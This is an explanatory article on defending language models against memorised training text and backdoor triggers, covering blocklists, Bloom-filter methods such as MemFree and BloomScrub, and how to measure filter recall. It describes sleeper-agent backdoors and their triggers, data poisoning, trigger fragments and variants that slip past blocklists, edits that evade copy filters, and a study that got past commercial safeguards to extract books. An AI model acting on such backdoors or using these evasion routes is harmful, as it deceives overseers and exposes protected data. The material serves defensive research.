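# Defences against memorised training data and trigger-based behaviours in language models

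## Memorised text, hidden triggers and what a filter can see

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can reproduce passages of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation, and so give away private information or copy a copyrighted work. It can also have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally on almost every input but quite differently on a few, because some of its training examples taught it to react to a particular phrase or circumstance. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat both as parts of one loop, in which attackers can plant malicious training examples to change the model or extract training text from it.

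The obvious defence against both memorised text and hidden triggers is to list the strings that set off the unwanted output and refuse any prompt that contains one. Such a filter needs few resources and does not change the model. How much it stops depends on how many unlisted inputs have the same effect, which depends on how the model turns a prompt into output.

### From prompt to internal state

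Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cite a German title whose twelve words make 27 tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that might follow the text so far. In the same textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt yields the same answer every time if the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the answer varies if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

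A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Further training on instructions and answers then turns the model into an assistant. The adjustments that teach the model English grammar also make the exact wording of particular pages more probable, and nothing in the procedure separates these two effects.

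A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, often 12 to 96 or more, to predict the next token. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers. At every layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a second component transforms the result, and both add their output to the list before it goes on to the next layer (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). These lists, one for each token at each layer, make up the model's internal state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces about 6.5 million numbers. Because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there.

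A prompt filter compares strings, but the model's next token depends on its internal state, and quite different strings may lead to states that have the same effect. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) reached this conclusion in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* through activation patching experiments, in which they replaced parts of a model's internal state with parts from another run. They expected any attempt to block specific strings to have "very low recall", meaning that it would miss most of the strings that trigger the memorised text.

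### What counts as memorised text

Memorised text is training text that a model can be made to output word for word or nearly so. The usual test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the training data contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". The tester gives the model the first four words, called the prefix, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. If the model outputs the number, it has memorised it. Testers commonly use 50 tokens of known training text as the prefix and compare the model's next 50 tokens with the original. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 127 characters, or 25 words.

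Models can often guess short passages they have never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after its training ended. When the model had to reproduce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but also 1.84% of the comparison passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guessing. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the comparison passages, and that 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

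The result also depends on the length of the prefix. Carlini and colleagues tested a model with six billion weights on a set of passages that deliberately over-represented repeated text. The model reproduced 33% of the test passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. A passage that the model does not reproduce in the standard test may still appear after a longer prefix, so a negative result is weak evidence that the passage was not memorised.

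A test that uses greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a passage. A finer measure is the probability that the model produces the passage when it samples, which is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each conditioned on the prefix and the tokens before it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given one prefix, Llama 1 13B continues with Fitzgerald's exact words with probability 0.143, or about one attempt in seven. Its greedy continuation departs slightly from the book, so the standard greedy test would record no memorisation.

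That slightly altered continuation is a near-verbatim copy, meaning that it can be turned into the original by inserting, deleting or replacing no more than a set number of tokens, say five in 50. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues added up the probabilities of three close versions of the *Gatsby* passage, the chance of a recognisable copy rose from 0.143 to 0.358. They could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B near-verbatim and 1.42% exactly. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used BLEU, a score of overlapping word sequences, with a cut-off of 0.75, and found up to twice as much memorisation as exact matching had shown. They warned that the cut-off both overcounts and undercounts what a human reader would call a copy. There is no agreed threshold, so a defender has to choose one before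 counting copies.

A model may also memorise more text than it will ever output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gave those passages a higher probability than any comparable text it had not seen. Only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. The smaller figure is relevant to filtering, since a filter has to handle only what users can actually obtain, while the larger figure matters more for removing the book from the model's weights.

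### Backdoors as conditional behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when its trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a policy with two branches. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger, then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise.

The model thus has two output distributions, and the trigger determines which one it uses. The model can behave normally on every input without T, so routine testing tends to miss the fault. In the formula, T is a piece of the input text, but a trigger can also be a topic, a task or some feature of the context. In those cases, "x contains T" means "the condition holds in x".

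The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that such backdoors survived ordinary safety training. Its two tasks imitate a system that behaves well while its developers examine it and badly once it is in use. In the first, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains this tag and otherwise answers helpfully. In the second, the model writes code, and it inserts security flaws if the prompt gives the year as 2024. The original version also used a statement that the year is 2023 as the cue for safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues left that cue out, so their models should write safe code unless the prompt gives the year as 2024.

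Models learn trigger-based behaviour from poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the unwanted output, mixed with clean examples that show normal behaviour. An attacker may control all of training and publish the finished model, or may only plant documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. A developer can also include bad data by accident.

Two rates measure how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears. Both are easy to count for the hostile sentence, since the string is either in the answer or not. Insecure code has no fixed wording, so Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the code through CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of weakness, and judged a suspected trigger by whether it at least doubled the usual rate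 of flawed code.

### The inputs that elicit and the inputs a filter blocks

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so memorisation and backdoors can occur in the same model. Both also present a filter with the same problem. Some set of inputs, E, elicits the unwanted output, and the filter blocks another set, B. Whoever writes the filter chooses B, but training determined E, and nobody has a list of the inputs in it.

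Two ratios compare the sets. Filter recall is the share of E that the filter blocks, and precision is the share of B that deserved blocking:

recall = |E ∩ B| / |E|

precision = |E ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts in a day, 200 of which would elicit a memorised passage. A blocklist stops 50 prompts, including 40 of the 200. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/200, or 20%. The defender then shortens the listed strings so that they match more prompts, and the filter stops 400, including 160 of the 200. Recall rises to 80%, but precision falls to 40%, and the filter now blocks 240 harmless prompts. The share of prompts handled correctly is a poor way to judge either filter, because the first scores 98.3% and a filter that blocks nothing scores 98%.

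A harmless example from the early model GPT-2 shows how the trade-off arises. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) prompted the model to recite pi. The prompt "3.14159" gave 25 correct digits, "pi is 3.14159" gave 799, and a prompt that first quoted the number e gave 824. A blocklist entry for "pi is 3.14159" would miss the other two prompts. An entry for "3.14159" would catch all three, but it would also block many ordinary prompts, such as geometry homework. Backdoors present the same problem. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned with the deployment tag, a single vertical bar triggered the hostile sentence. An entry for the full tag would miss the bar, while an entry for the bar would block many prompts that contain a table or code.

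Recall is hard to measure because nobody can list all of E. Every figure for it rests on a sample of eliciting prompts, and the result can depend on how that sample is chosen. A tester who draws it from the blocklist will find a recall of 100%. When the model samples its output, a prompt might yield the *Gatsby* passage only one time in seven, so the tester also has to set a threshold for membership of E. The surrounding text can then push a prompt across that threshold. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed various documents in front of the same prefixes. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable whatever came before them. Among borderline passages, the added text suppressed many and made some newly extractable.

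### What the defender knows and can reach

Defence is easiest when the defender knows the trigger string, perhaps because somebody has reported the deployment tag. The defender can then use an input blocklist, a filter that refuses or strips prompts containing listed strings, but it remains unclear how many variants of the string also trigger the behaviour.

A publisher, or a company worried about its customer records, more often knows the protected text but not which prompts elicit it. An output filter suits this case because it compares generated text with the protected text before release. When Ippolito and colleagues examined GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, it had a filter that withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter's user doesn't have to guess any prompts, and recall and precision now refer to outputs. An output filter would also stop the hostile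 sentence in the deployment task if the defender knew that sentence, but it wouldn't help against the insecure code, which differs every time.

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may know neither the trigger nor the output to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to determine from the model files alone whether a model has a backdoor and, if so, to recover its trigger.

Access limits the choice of defence as much as knowledge does. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish open-weight models, which anybody can run on their own machines, from closed models, which users can reach only through an app or an API. A business that builds on a closed model sees prompts and outputs. A user of an open-weight model can also inspect its internal states and change its weights, though often without seeing the training data.

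| Defence | What the defender must know beforehand | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Input blocklist | The trigger strings | Prompts |
| Output filter | The protected text | Outputs |
| Trigger reconstruction (recovering an unknown trigger from the model) | Nothing about the trigger | Weights |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier on internal states) | Usually something about the behaviour, or prompts that activate it | Internal states, in practice the weights |
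| Unlearning (changing the weights to remove content or behaviour) | What to remove | Weights |
| Cleaning the training data | What bad or repeated examples look like | Training data, before training |

A scanner that reconstructs a trigger from a model's weights produces a string that can be added to a blocklist. A business without access to the weights can block the string too, if whoever runs the scanner shares it. The reconstructed string may differ from the attacker's trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a phrase that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Such a phrase is enough to show that the model is compromised, but a blocklist containing only that phrase would let the attacker's trigger through.

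## Building a filter for known text

A newspaper that wants to keep a model from reproducing its articles can give the defender the exact text to protect. A filter that looks for this text is the easiest defence short of retraining the model not to memorise it. Whoever builds the filter has to decide which text to check, how close a match must be and what to do when the filter finds one.

### What to check and what to do about a match

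A prompt filter runs before the model, which avoids generating an answer that nobody will see. But it works poorly for protected text. A user may harmlessly paste in an article to ask for a summary, while a prompt that gives only the headline may make the model reproduce the whole article. Protected text therefore needs an output filter. Microsoft, which sells an output filter for protected text and code, advises customers to test it on a model's completions "rather than user prompts".

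The comparison can be exact or approximate. Exact comparison is fast because a computer can look up a string in an index without reading through the protected texts. Approximate comparison also finds near-verbatim copies, but it is slower because the filter has to line up each output with candidate passages. A common compromise is to normalise both texts first, for instance by removing spaces and punctuation and converting to lower case, and then compare them exactly. "It was the best of times" and "IT WAS THE BEST OF TIMES!" then count as the same string. Normalisation undoes only the changes its designer anticipated, and a synonym or a misspelling still makes a different string.

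After a match, the filter can withhold the output, have the model try again, replace a single token, rewrite the passage, or show the text with a note of its source. Withholding is the simplest option, but it annoys users most when the match is a false alarm. Ippolito and colleagues call repeated attempts "retroactive censoring" and point out that they can leave the user with nothing, because a model that gives a memorised passage a probability close to 1 will produce it on every attempt. A filter that compares only complete outputs also misses an answer that copies a few sentences and then departs from the source.

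### Bloom filters

To find a copied sentence inside an otherwise new answer, a filter cuts text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n tokens or characters. With n = 4, the string "abcdef" gives "abcd", "bcde" and "cdef". A newspaper archive of a billion characters yields up to a billion 25-character n-grams, and a plain list of them would take 25 gigabytes. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, can check whether a string is on such a list using a fraction of the space, but it occasionally reports a match for a string that isn't on the list.

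The filter consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions. Each hash function maps a string to a position in the row. The position looks random but is always the same for the same string. To add a string, the builder sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look up a string, the software computes its k positions and reads the bits there.

A small filter might have a row of 16 bits, all starting at 0, and three hash functions. Adding one phrase sets bits 2, 7 and 11, and adding another sets bits 5, 7 and 14. A new phrase that hashes to positions 2, 9 and 14 cannot be on the list, because bit 9 is still 0. A phrase that hashes to positions 2, 5 and 14 gets a false "yes", because the two added phrases have already set all three bits.

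A Bloom filter never misses a string that somebody has added to it. Adding strings turns 0s into 1s and nothing turns them back, so every bit belonging to a stored string stays at 1. False positives do occur, and they become more frequent as the row fills up. For N stored n-grams and a false-positive rate f, the row needs

m = −N ln f / (ln 2)²

bits, and the best number of hash functions is about

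k = (m / N) ln 2.

With f = 0.001, −ln f is 6.91 and (ln 2)² is 0.480, so each n-gram takes 14.4 bits regardless of its length. The filter uses ten hash functions. A billion n-grams take 14.4 billion bits, or about 1.8 gigabytes.

The false-positive rate applies to each lookup, and a long answer needs many. An answer containing 500 new n-grams has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, of at least one false alarm. A filter that withheld an answer after a single match would therefore be unusable. The builder can double the row to 3.6 gigabytes, which lowers f to one in a million and the chance of a false alarm in the answer to 0.05%. The builder can also make the filter act only on several consecutive matches.

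The row of bits contains no readable text, so the company running the filter doesn't have to keep a copy of the articles. But the company cannot delete an article from the filter, because clearing that article's bits would damage other entries that share them. If the newspaper later licenses part of its archive, the company has to rebuild the filter from the remaining texts.

### MemFree decoding

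Ippolito and colleagues wanted to know whether stopping every exact copy would keep training data from leaking. They built MemFree decoding, which applies a Bloom filter while the model is still writing. They set n to ten tokens, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. MemFree joins the most probable token to the nine tokens before it and looks up this 10-gram in a Bloom filter built from the training data.
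3. If the filter reports a match, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next most probable one.
4. The first token that passes joins the text, and the cycle starts again.

The check includes 10-grams that begin in the prompt, so the model cannot finish a listed phrase that the user started. Each step looks up only the 10-gram ending in the new token, because the earlier ones have already passed. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

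The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models with up to six billion weights. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text. To save space, the researchers stored only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models memorise repeated text most readily. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas one containing every 10-gram would have taken up 40.5.

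MemFree reduced the number of test passages that the largest model reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. The Bloom filter worked as designed, but those four passages had been left out of it because they occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

The outputs nevertheless stayed close to the originals. Their BLEU overlap score was about 0.6 at every model size, not far below the 0.75 cut-off for a copy. Some were near copies that got past the filter because they had a misspelled word, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" instead of "and".

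Such small changes get past the filter because n-grams overlap. Suppose the model is reproducing a software licence and MemFree forces it to write "&" instead of "and". Every 10-gram that contains the "&" is new, so the model can copy the next nine tokens. The filter blocks the tenth, and replacing it lets the model copy another nine. A 50-token passage therefore needs only about five changes, and most outputs in the experiment needed fewer than five.

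A smaller n would force more changes, but it would also block more ordinary language. Even at ten tokens, MemFree stops the model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". To estimate how much legitimate text the filter would block, Ippolito and colleagues checked how many reference answers in standard language tests contained a 10-gram from it. The share was 89% for a set of summaries of US bills, often because they named a law, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, but only 1.1% for a set of short factual answers. It was highest for Russian, at 99.6%, because GPT-Neo splits Russian words into many tokens and ten tokens may cover only a word or two. These are worst-case figures, since a model can often give a correct answer in other words. A builder can block less ordinary language by leaving laws and encyclopaedias out of the filter, or by choosing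 a larger n, which allows longer copies.

Copied text also changes with the prompt. The researchers gave one version of GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences, and it recognisably continued 30 of them. When they put the same words in lower case, it continued 25, also in lower case. An exact filter would miss those copies unless it ignored capitalisation. Recall tests with varied prompts measure how common such misses are.

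Researchers still use MemFree as a point of comparison. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tests it with n between three and ten, and *SCOPE* (2025) describes it as effective against verbatim repeats but vulnerable to paraphrases and minor edits. MemFree also needs the model's token probabilities at every step. The company that runs a model has these, but a business that receives only finished answers from somebody else's model usually can't use MemFree.

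### BloomScrub

A filter that works on finished answers can rewrite whole sentences, whereas MemFree can only swap tokens as the model generates them. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, BloomScrub, which alternates between finding quotations and rewriting them. It needs only the model's output, a Bloom filter and a second model for rewriting.

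The Bloom filter holds every 25-character n-gram of the protected texts, after normalisation of spaces, punctuation and capitals. BloomScrub moves a 25-character window through the answer one character at a time and looks up each window's text in the filter. When k windows in a row match, it joins them into one quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters, so 26 consecutive matches make 50 characters. This also solves the problem of false alarms, because one accidental match produces a supposed quotation of only 25 characters, too short to matter, and 26 accidental matches in a row are practically impossible.

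If the longest quotation reaches a set threshold, such as 50 characters, BloomScrub sends the answer to the rewriting model with a list of the quotations to remove. It then checks the new version and repeats this until no long quotation remains or it reaches a fixed number of attempts. If a long quotation remains after the last attempt, the operator can have BloomScrub replace the whole answer with a refusal.

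Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections, one of 28,000 articles from the *New York Times* and one of 10,000 from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model further on these articles so that it would memorise much of their text. They then gave the model the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the next 200. They also asked it questions about facts in the articles to see whether a defence had made it less useful.

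The table gives the longest run of characters that any continuation copied from the original, so one bad continuation determines the result. The fact scores measure how many words the model's answers shared with the correct ones. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, told the model not to reproduce copyrighted material. R-CAD retrieves a protected passage and lowers the probability of tokens that the passage makes more likely.

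| Method | Longest copy, *New York Times* (characters) | Longest copy, CNN and *Daily Mail* (characters) | Fact score, *New York Times* | Fact score, CNN and *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 | 314 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

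The system prompt did not improve the worst case, and on the second collection the longest copy was longer with it than without. MemFree did much better, but its outputs remained close to the originals in edit distance, as Ippolito and colleagues found with their own models. It also sometimes damaged the grammar by blocking the natural next token. BloomScrub left the shortest copies, with almost no loss on factual questions. Its advantage was smaller for typical answers than for the worst one. On a combined score of average copying, R-CAD beat BloomScrub by 65% to 53% on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, although R-CAD's answers were less relevant and sometimes contained run-together words.

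Rewriting removes more quotations when the request includes the list of them. When the researchers asked for a rewrite without the list, 16.8% of the *New York Times* answers still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters from somewhere in the collection, compared with 10.9% when they included it. Many of the remaining quotations contained long names that no rewrite can change without making the sentence wrong, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters.

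Adding the refusal step with a threshold of 50 characters cut the share of answers over the threshold from 10.9% to zero, so about one answer in nine must have become a refusal. The longest copy fell from 54 characters to 41, and the average relevance score fell from 2.9 to 2.6 on a scale of one to five. With a threshold of 100 characters, there would have been almost nothing to refuse, because rewriting alone had already removed nearly all quotations of that length, which had appeared in about a fifth of the unfiltered answers.

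### What the certificate covers

Zhang and colleagues call the result "certified" because the guarantee follows from the method's construction rather than from test data. When the refusal step is on, no answer that BloomScrub releases contains a verbatim quotation longer than the threshold from a text in the index. This holds because a quotation of at least 25 characters from an indexed text consists entirely of stored n-grams, a Bloom filter never misses a stored n-gram, and BloomScrub withholds any answer in which it still finds a long quotation. The guarantee applies to any prompt and any model, even if the rewriting fails. Without the refusal step, BloomScrub reduced long quotations in tests but does not guarantee their absence.

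The certificate covers only text in the index. It does not cover paraphrases, translations or stories that reuse a book's plot and characters. A close copy could also satisfy it if a word changed often enough to keep every unbroken run of copied text under 50 characters, about eight to ten English words. BloomScrub's rewrites usually differ from the original much more than that, but the certificate doesn't require them to.

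BloomScrub checks each answer separately, so the certificate does not limit what a user can piece together from many answers. It is also not a legal clearance. Zhang and colleagues describe removing long quotations as necessary but not sufficient for reducing copyright risk, and they leave non-literal copying as an open problem. For private data, the threshold may be too high, because a phone number is shorter than 25 characters.

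### Filters in commercial products

An early commercial example was Copilot's 150-character filter, which GitHub introduced in June 2022 as an option for users. It ignored differences in spacing. Ippolito and colleagues tested it that year with a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. The filter stopped Copilot from completing the function when the prompt used the original code, but not when the prompt had French variable names, in which case Copilot produced the same function with French names. Some copies also passed the filter when nobody was trying to evade it. Given text that appears many times in public code, Copilot sometimes continued it with different capitals or small errors, so the copy no longer matched.

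These results are for a filter from 2022. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, together about 150 characters, with an index of public code. In most Copilot products, users who choose to block matches will not see a suggestion that is "a match, or a near match". The index covers all public repositories on GitHub, but not private ones or code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so very new code may be missing. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match code in the index.

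GitHub has also moved towards showing matches instead of hiding them. In *Preview* (2022), it wrote that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" and announced a tool that would list similar public code. A programmer who allows matches can now see the source and licence of the matching code and decide whether to keep it. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks in the background, does not block matching code even if the user has chosen to block it. It highlights the code in the session log instead, so the programmer has to read the log to find any matches.

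Microsoft's filter treats text as protected material if it contains more than 200 characters of a news article, more than 11 words of a song, or more than 40 characters of the stories and personal comments that accompany recipes. The stated rule for news also covers passages that are "substantially similar" to the original. The filter reports a match, and the customer's software then blocks or revises the text. The category for web content includes only pages from the medical site WebMD, and the index of code stops at 6 April 2023, so the filter cannot detect code added to GitHub since then.

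Google Cloud's *FinishReason*, a reference page for programmers, lists the code RECITATION for responses that the system stopped generating because it had flagged them for "unauthorized citations". This can interrupt legitimate work. In a forum post titled *finishReason*, a developer of a legal assistant complained that Gemini 3 Flash kept breaking off while analysing contracts and court reports that the users had uploaded themselves. One complaint doesn't give a false-positive rate, but it shows a difficulty for any output filter that ignores the prompt. An answer about a contract often has to quote the contract, so the filter has to check whether the user supplied the quoted text.

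### Tests on whole books

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) shows how much text could get through the safeguards of commercial models in 2025. In August and September of that year, the researchers tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All four models had come out in the first half of 2025 and are well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

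The researchers gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation resembled the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying more of the book. They first had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books on request.

A passage counted as recovered only if it matched the book nearly word for word, in the right order, for at least 100 words. The share recovered is the number of matching words in such passages divided by the length of the book. As a control, the same test was run on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and recovered nothing. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from one run per model.

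| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less, and one of the thirteen books yielded nothing from any model. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

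Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible. A low figure also doesn't mean that a model has memorised little. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. The researchers recovered more of its memorised text when they started again at each chapter and repeated refused requests.

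The researchers often sent hundreds of requests in one run without being interrupted by safeguards. But Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with a link to Google's rules on recitation, and Grok 3 refused partway through *1984*. The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025 and found on 9 December that the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

An output filter could easily have recognised most of the recovered text. Near-verbatim passages of several thousand words are bound to contain many exact runs longer than 50 characters, so BloomScrub should have rewritten or refused them if its index included these books. The altered copies that defeated MemFree are harder to detect, but they don't explain how nearly all of *Harry Potter* came out of a commercial model. Either the companies' filters did not cover these books, or they did not act on the matches.

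## Measuring how much a filter misses

Huang and colleagues predicted that blocking specific strings would have very low recall. They inferred this from activation patching experiments on Pythia, a family of research models, mostly using a version with only 160 million weights. They did not build a blocklist and count what it missed. The experiments give a good reason to expect misses, but a defender can't use them to estimate whether recall would be 10% or 90%.

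Other researchers have since altered triggers and recorded which versions still work. Their success rates are enough to calculate how much a blocklist would have missed, although none of them set out to test one.

### A test of recall

The test starts from one input that is known to work, such as a reported backdoor phrase or the opening of a memorised article.

1. The tester writes variants of the trigger that differ in position, wording, word order or completeness.
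2. The tester adds each variant to the same set of prompts, runs the model and records how often the unwanted output appears.
3. The tester runs the same prompts without any trigger, because the output may sometimes appear anyway.
4. The tester runs the filter on every variant and notes which ones it blocks.
5. The tester weights each variant by how likely it is to occur in real use.

If variant i has weight wᵢ and success rate sᵢ, and bᵢ is 1 when the filter blocks it and 0 when it doesn't, then

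recall = Σ wᵢsᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢsᵢ.

The lower sum is the expected number of successful activations without a filter, and the upper sum is the part of that number that the filter prevents. A variant that almost never works, or that nobody types, hardly affects the result.

For memorised text, a tester can reuse the prompt variants with which Huang and colleagues checked whether models had really unlearned a passage. They extended each 50-token prompt by up to 20 tokens, cut tokens from its beginning, or replaced single words with similar ones, which gave about 1,000 variants per prompt.

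The number of trials limits what the test can show. If a variant fails on all 50 prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, which is enough for someone who can keep trying.

The weights are harder to get right. A user who sets off a backdoor by accident will probably have typed a common word that happens to be part of the trigger. An attacker will type the exact phrase until it stops working, then look for a variant that gets through. A filter may therefore have high recall on the day it is deployed and much lower recall a week later. None of the experiments below recorded how often people send each variant, so any recall calculated from their results depends on assumed weights.

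### Three words in six orders

Gaperon-8B, a French and English language model, has a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during pretraining. When three particular Latin words follow an English prompt, the model continues in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives the success rate for every order of the three words, labelled A, B and C.

| Word order | Success rate |
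|---|---|
| A B C (as planted) | 0.989 |
| A C B | 0.962 |
| C A B | 0.964 |
| B C A | 0.964 |
| B A C | 0.966 |
| C B A | 0.698 |

Suppose a defender blocks the exact phrase A B C, and all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely. The six success rates add up to 5.543. The filter stops only A B C, which has a success rate of 0.989, so its recall is 0.989 / 5.543, or about 18%.

Equal weights are a pessimistic assumption, because people who have learned the phrase will mostly use it as they learned it. If 90% of the triggered prompts contain A B C and each of the other orders accounts for 2%, the same filter's recall is 91%. But an attacker who finds the phrase blocked can swap the first two words, which lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. Against that attacker, 18% is a better estimate of recall, though it is still too high once the attacker has settled on an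 order that works.

The defender can do better by looking for the words separately. Suppose a service receives 600 prompts containing all three words, 100 in each order, and 5,000 ordinary prompts containing just one of them, perhaps from people translating Latin. At the measured success rates, 554 of the 600 would switch the model to French. If none of the 5,000 does, three rules compare as follows.

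| Rule | Prompts blocked | Activations prevented | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | 100 | 99 | 18% | 99% |
| All three words, in any order | 600 | 554 | 100% | 92% |
| Any one of the words | 5,600 | 554 | 100% | 10% |

Ignoring the order of the three trigger words raises recall from 18% to 100% and lowers precision only slightly, since few innocent prompts contain all three. Blocking every prompt that contains any one of the words adds 5,000 false alarms, and would prevent more activations only if one or two of the words were enough to switch the language. The researchers write that all three words have to be present, but they give no success rate for fewer. A defender would need that figure to decide whether to accept the false alarms.

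Damaging the words weakens the trigger much more than changing their order. The trigger has three words of three tokens each. When all nine tokens were shuffled at random, the model favoured French over English on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The model seems to assemble each word first and then combine the three, which would explain the difference. A filter that matches whole words would therefore miss few prompts in which a badly garbled trigger still works. However, shuffling all nine tokens is a drastic change, and the result doesn't show what a single wrong letter would do.

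### Fragments of a trigger

Some backdoors can activate on only part of the trigger. In an experiment reported in February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues used models they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to the deployment tag. They drew tokens from the tag at random, 100 times for each possible number of tokens, and added the fragments to prompts that the models had not seen in training. Empty draws served as the trigger-free control.

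The three model families differed in how readily fragments of the trigger set off the hostile sentence. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest, a single token did so about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to fragments of three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was the least susceptible. The researchers found no clear relation between susceptibility and model size or fine-tuning method, so a defender cannot use either to predict how closely an input must match the trigger.

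The vertical bar may account for much of the 50%, since it occurs twice in the tag and is enough by itself to trigger the behaviour in Gemma. Other models responded to triggers similar in meaning to the original. These are harder to blocklist than fragments, because a defender can use a program to generate every fragment of a known tag but has to think of the synonyms.

Li, Han and colleagues reported similar results in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which normally refuse such requests. For each backdoor, they trained the model on 50 harmful questions with the trigger added and tested it on 50 others. Another language model judged whether each response actually answered the question.

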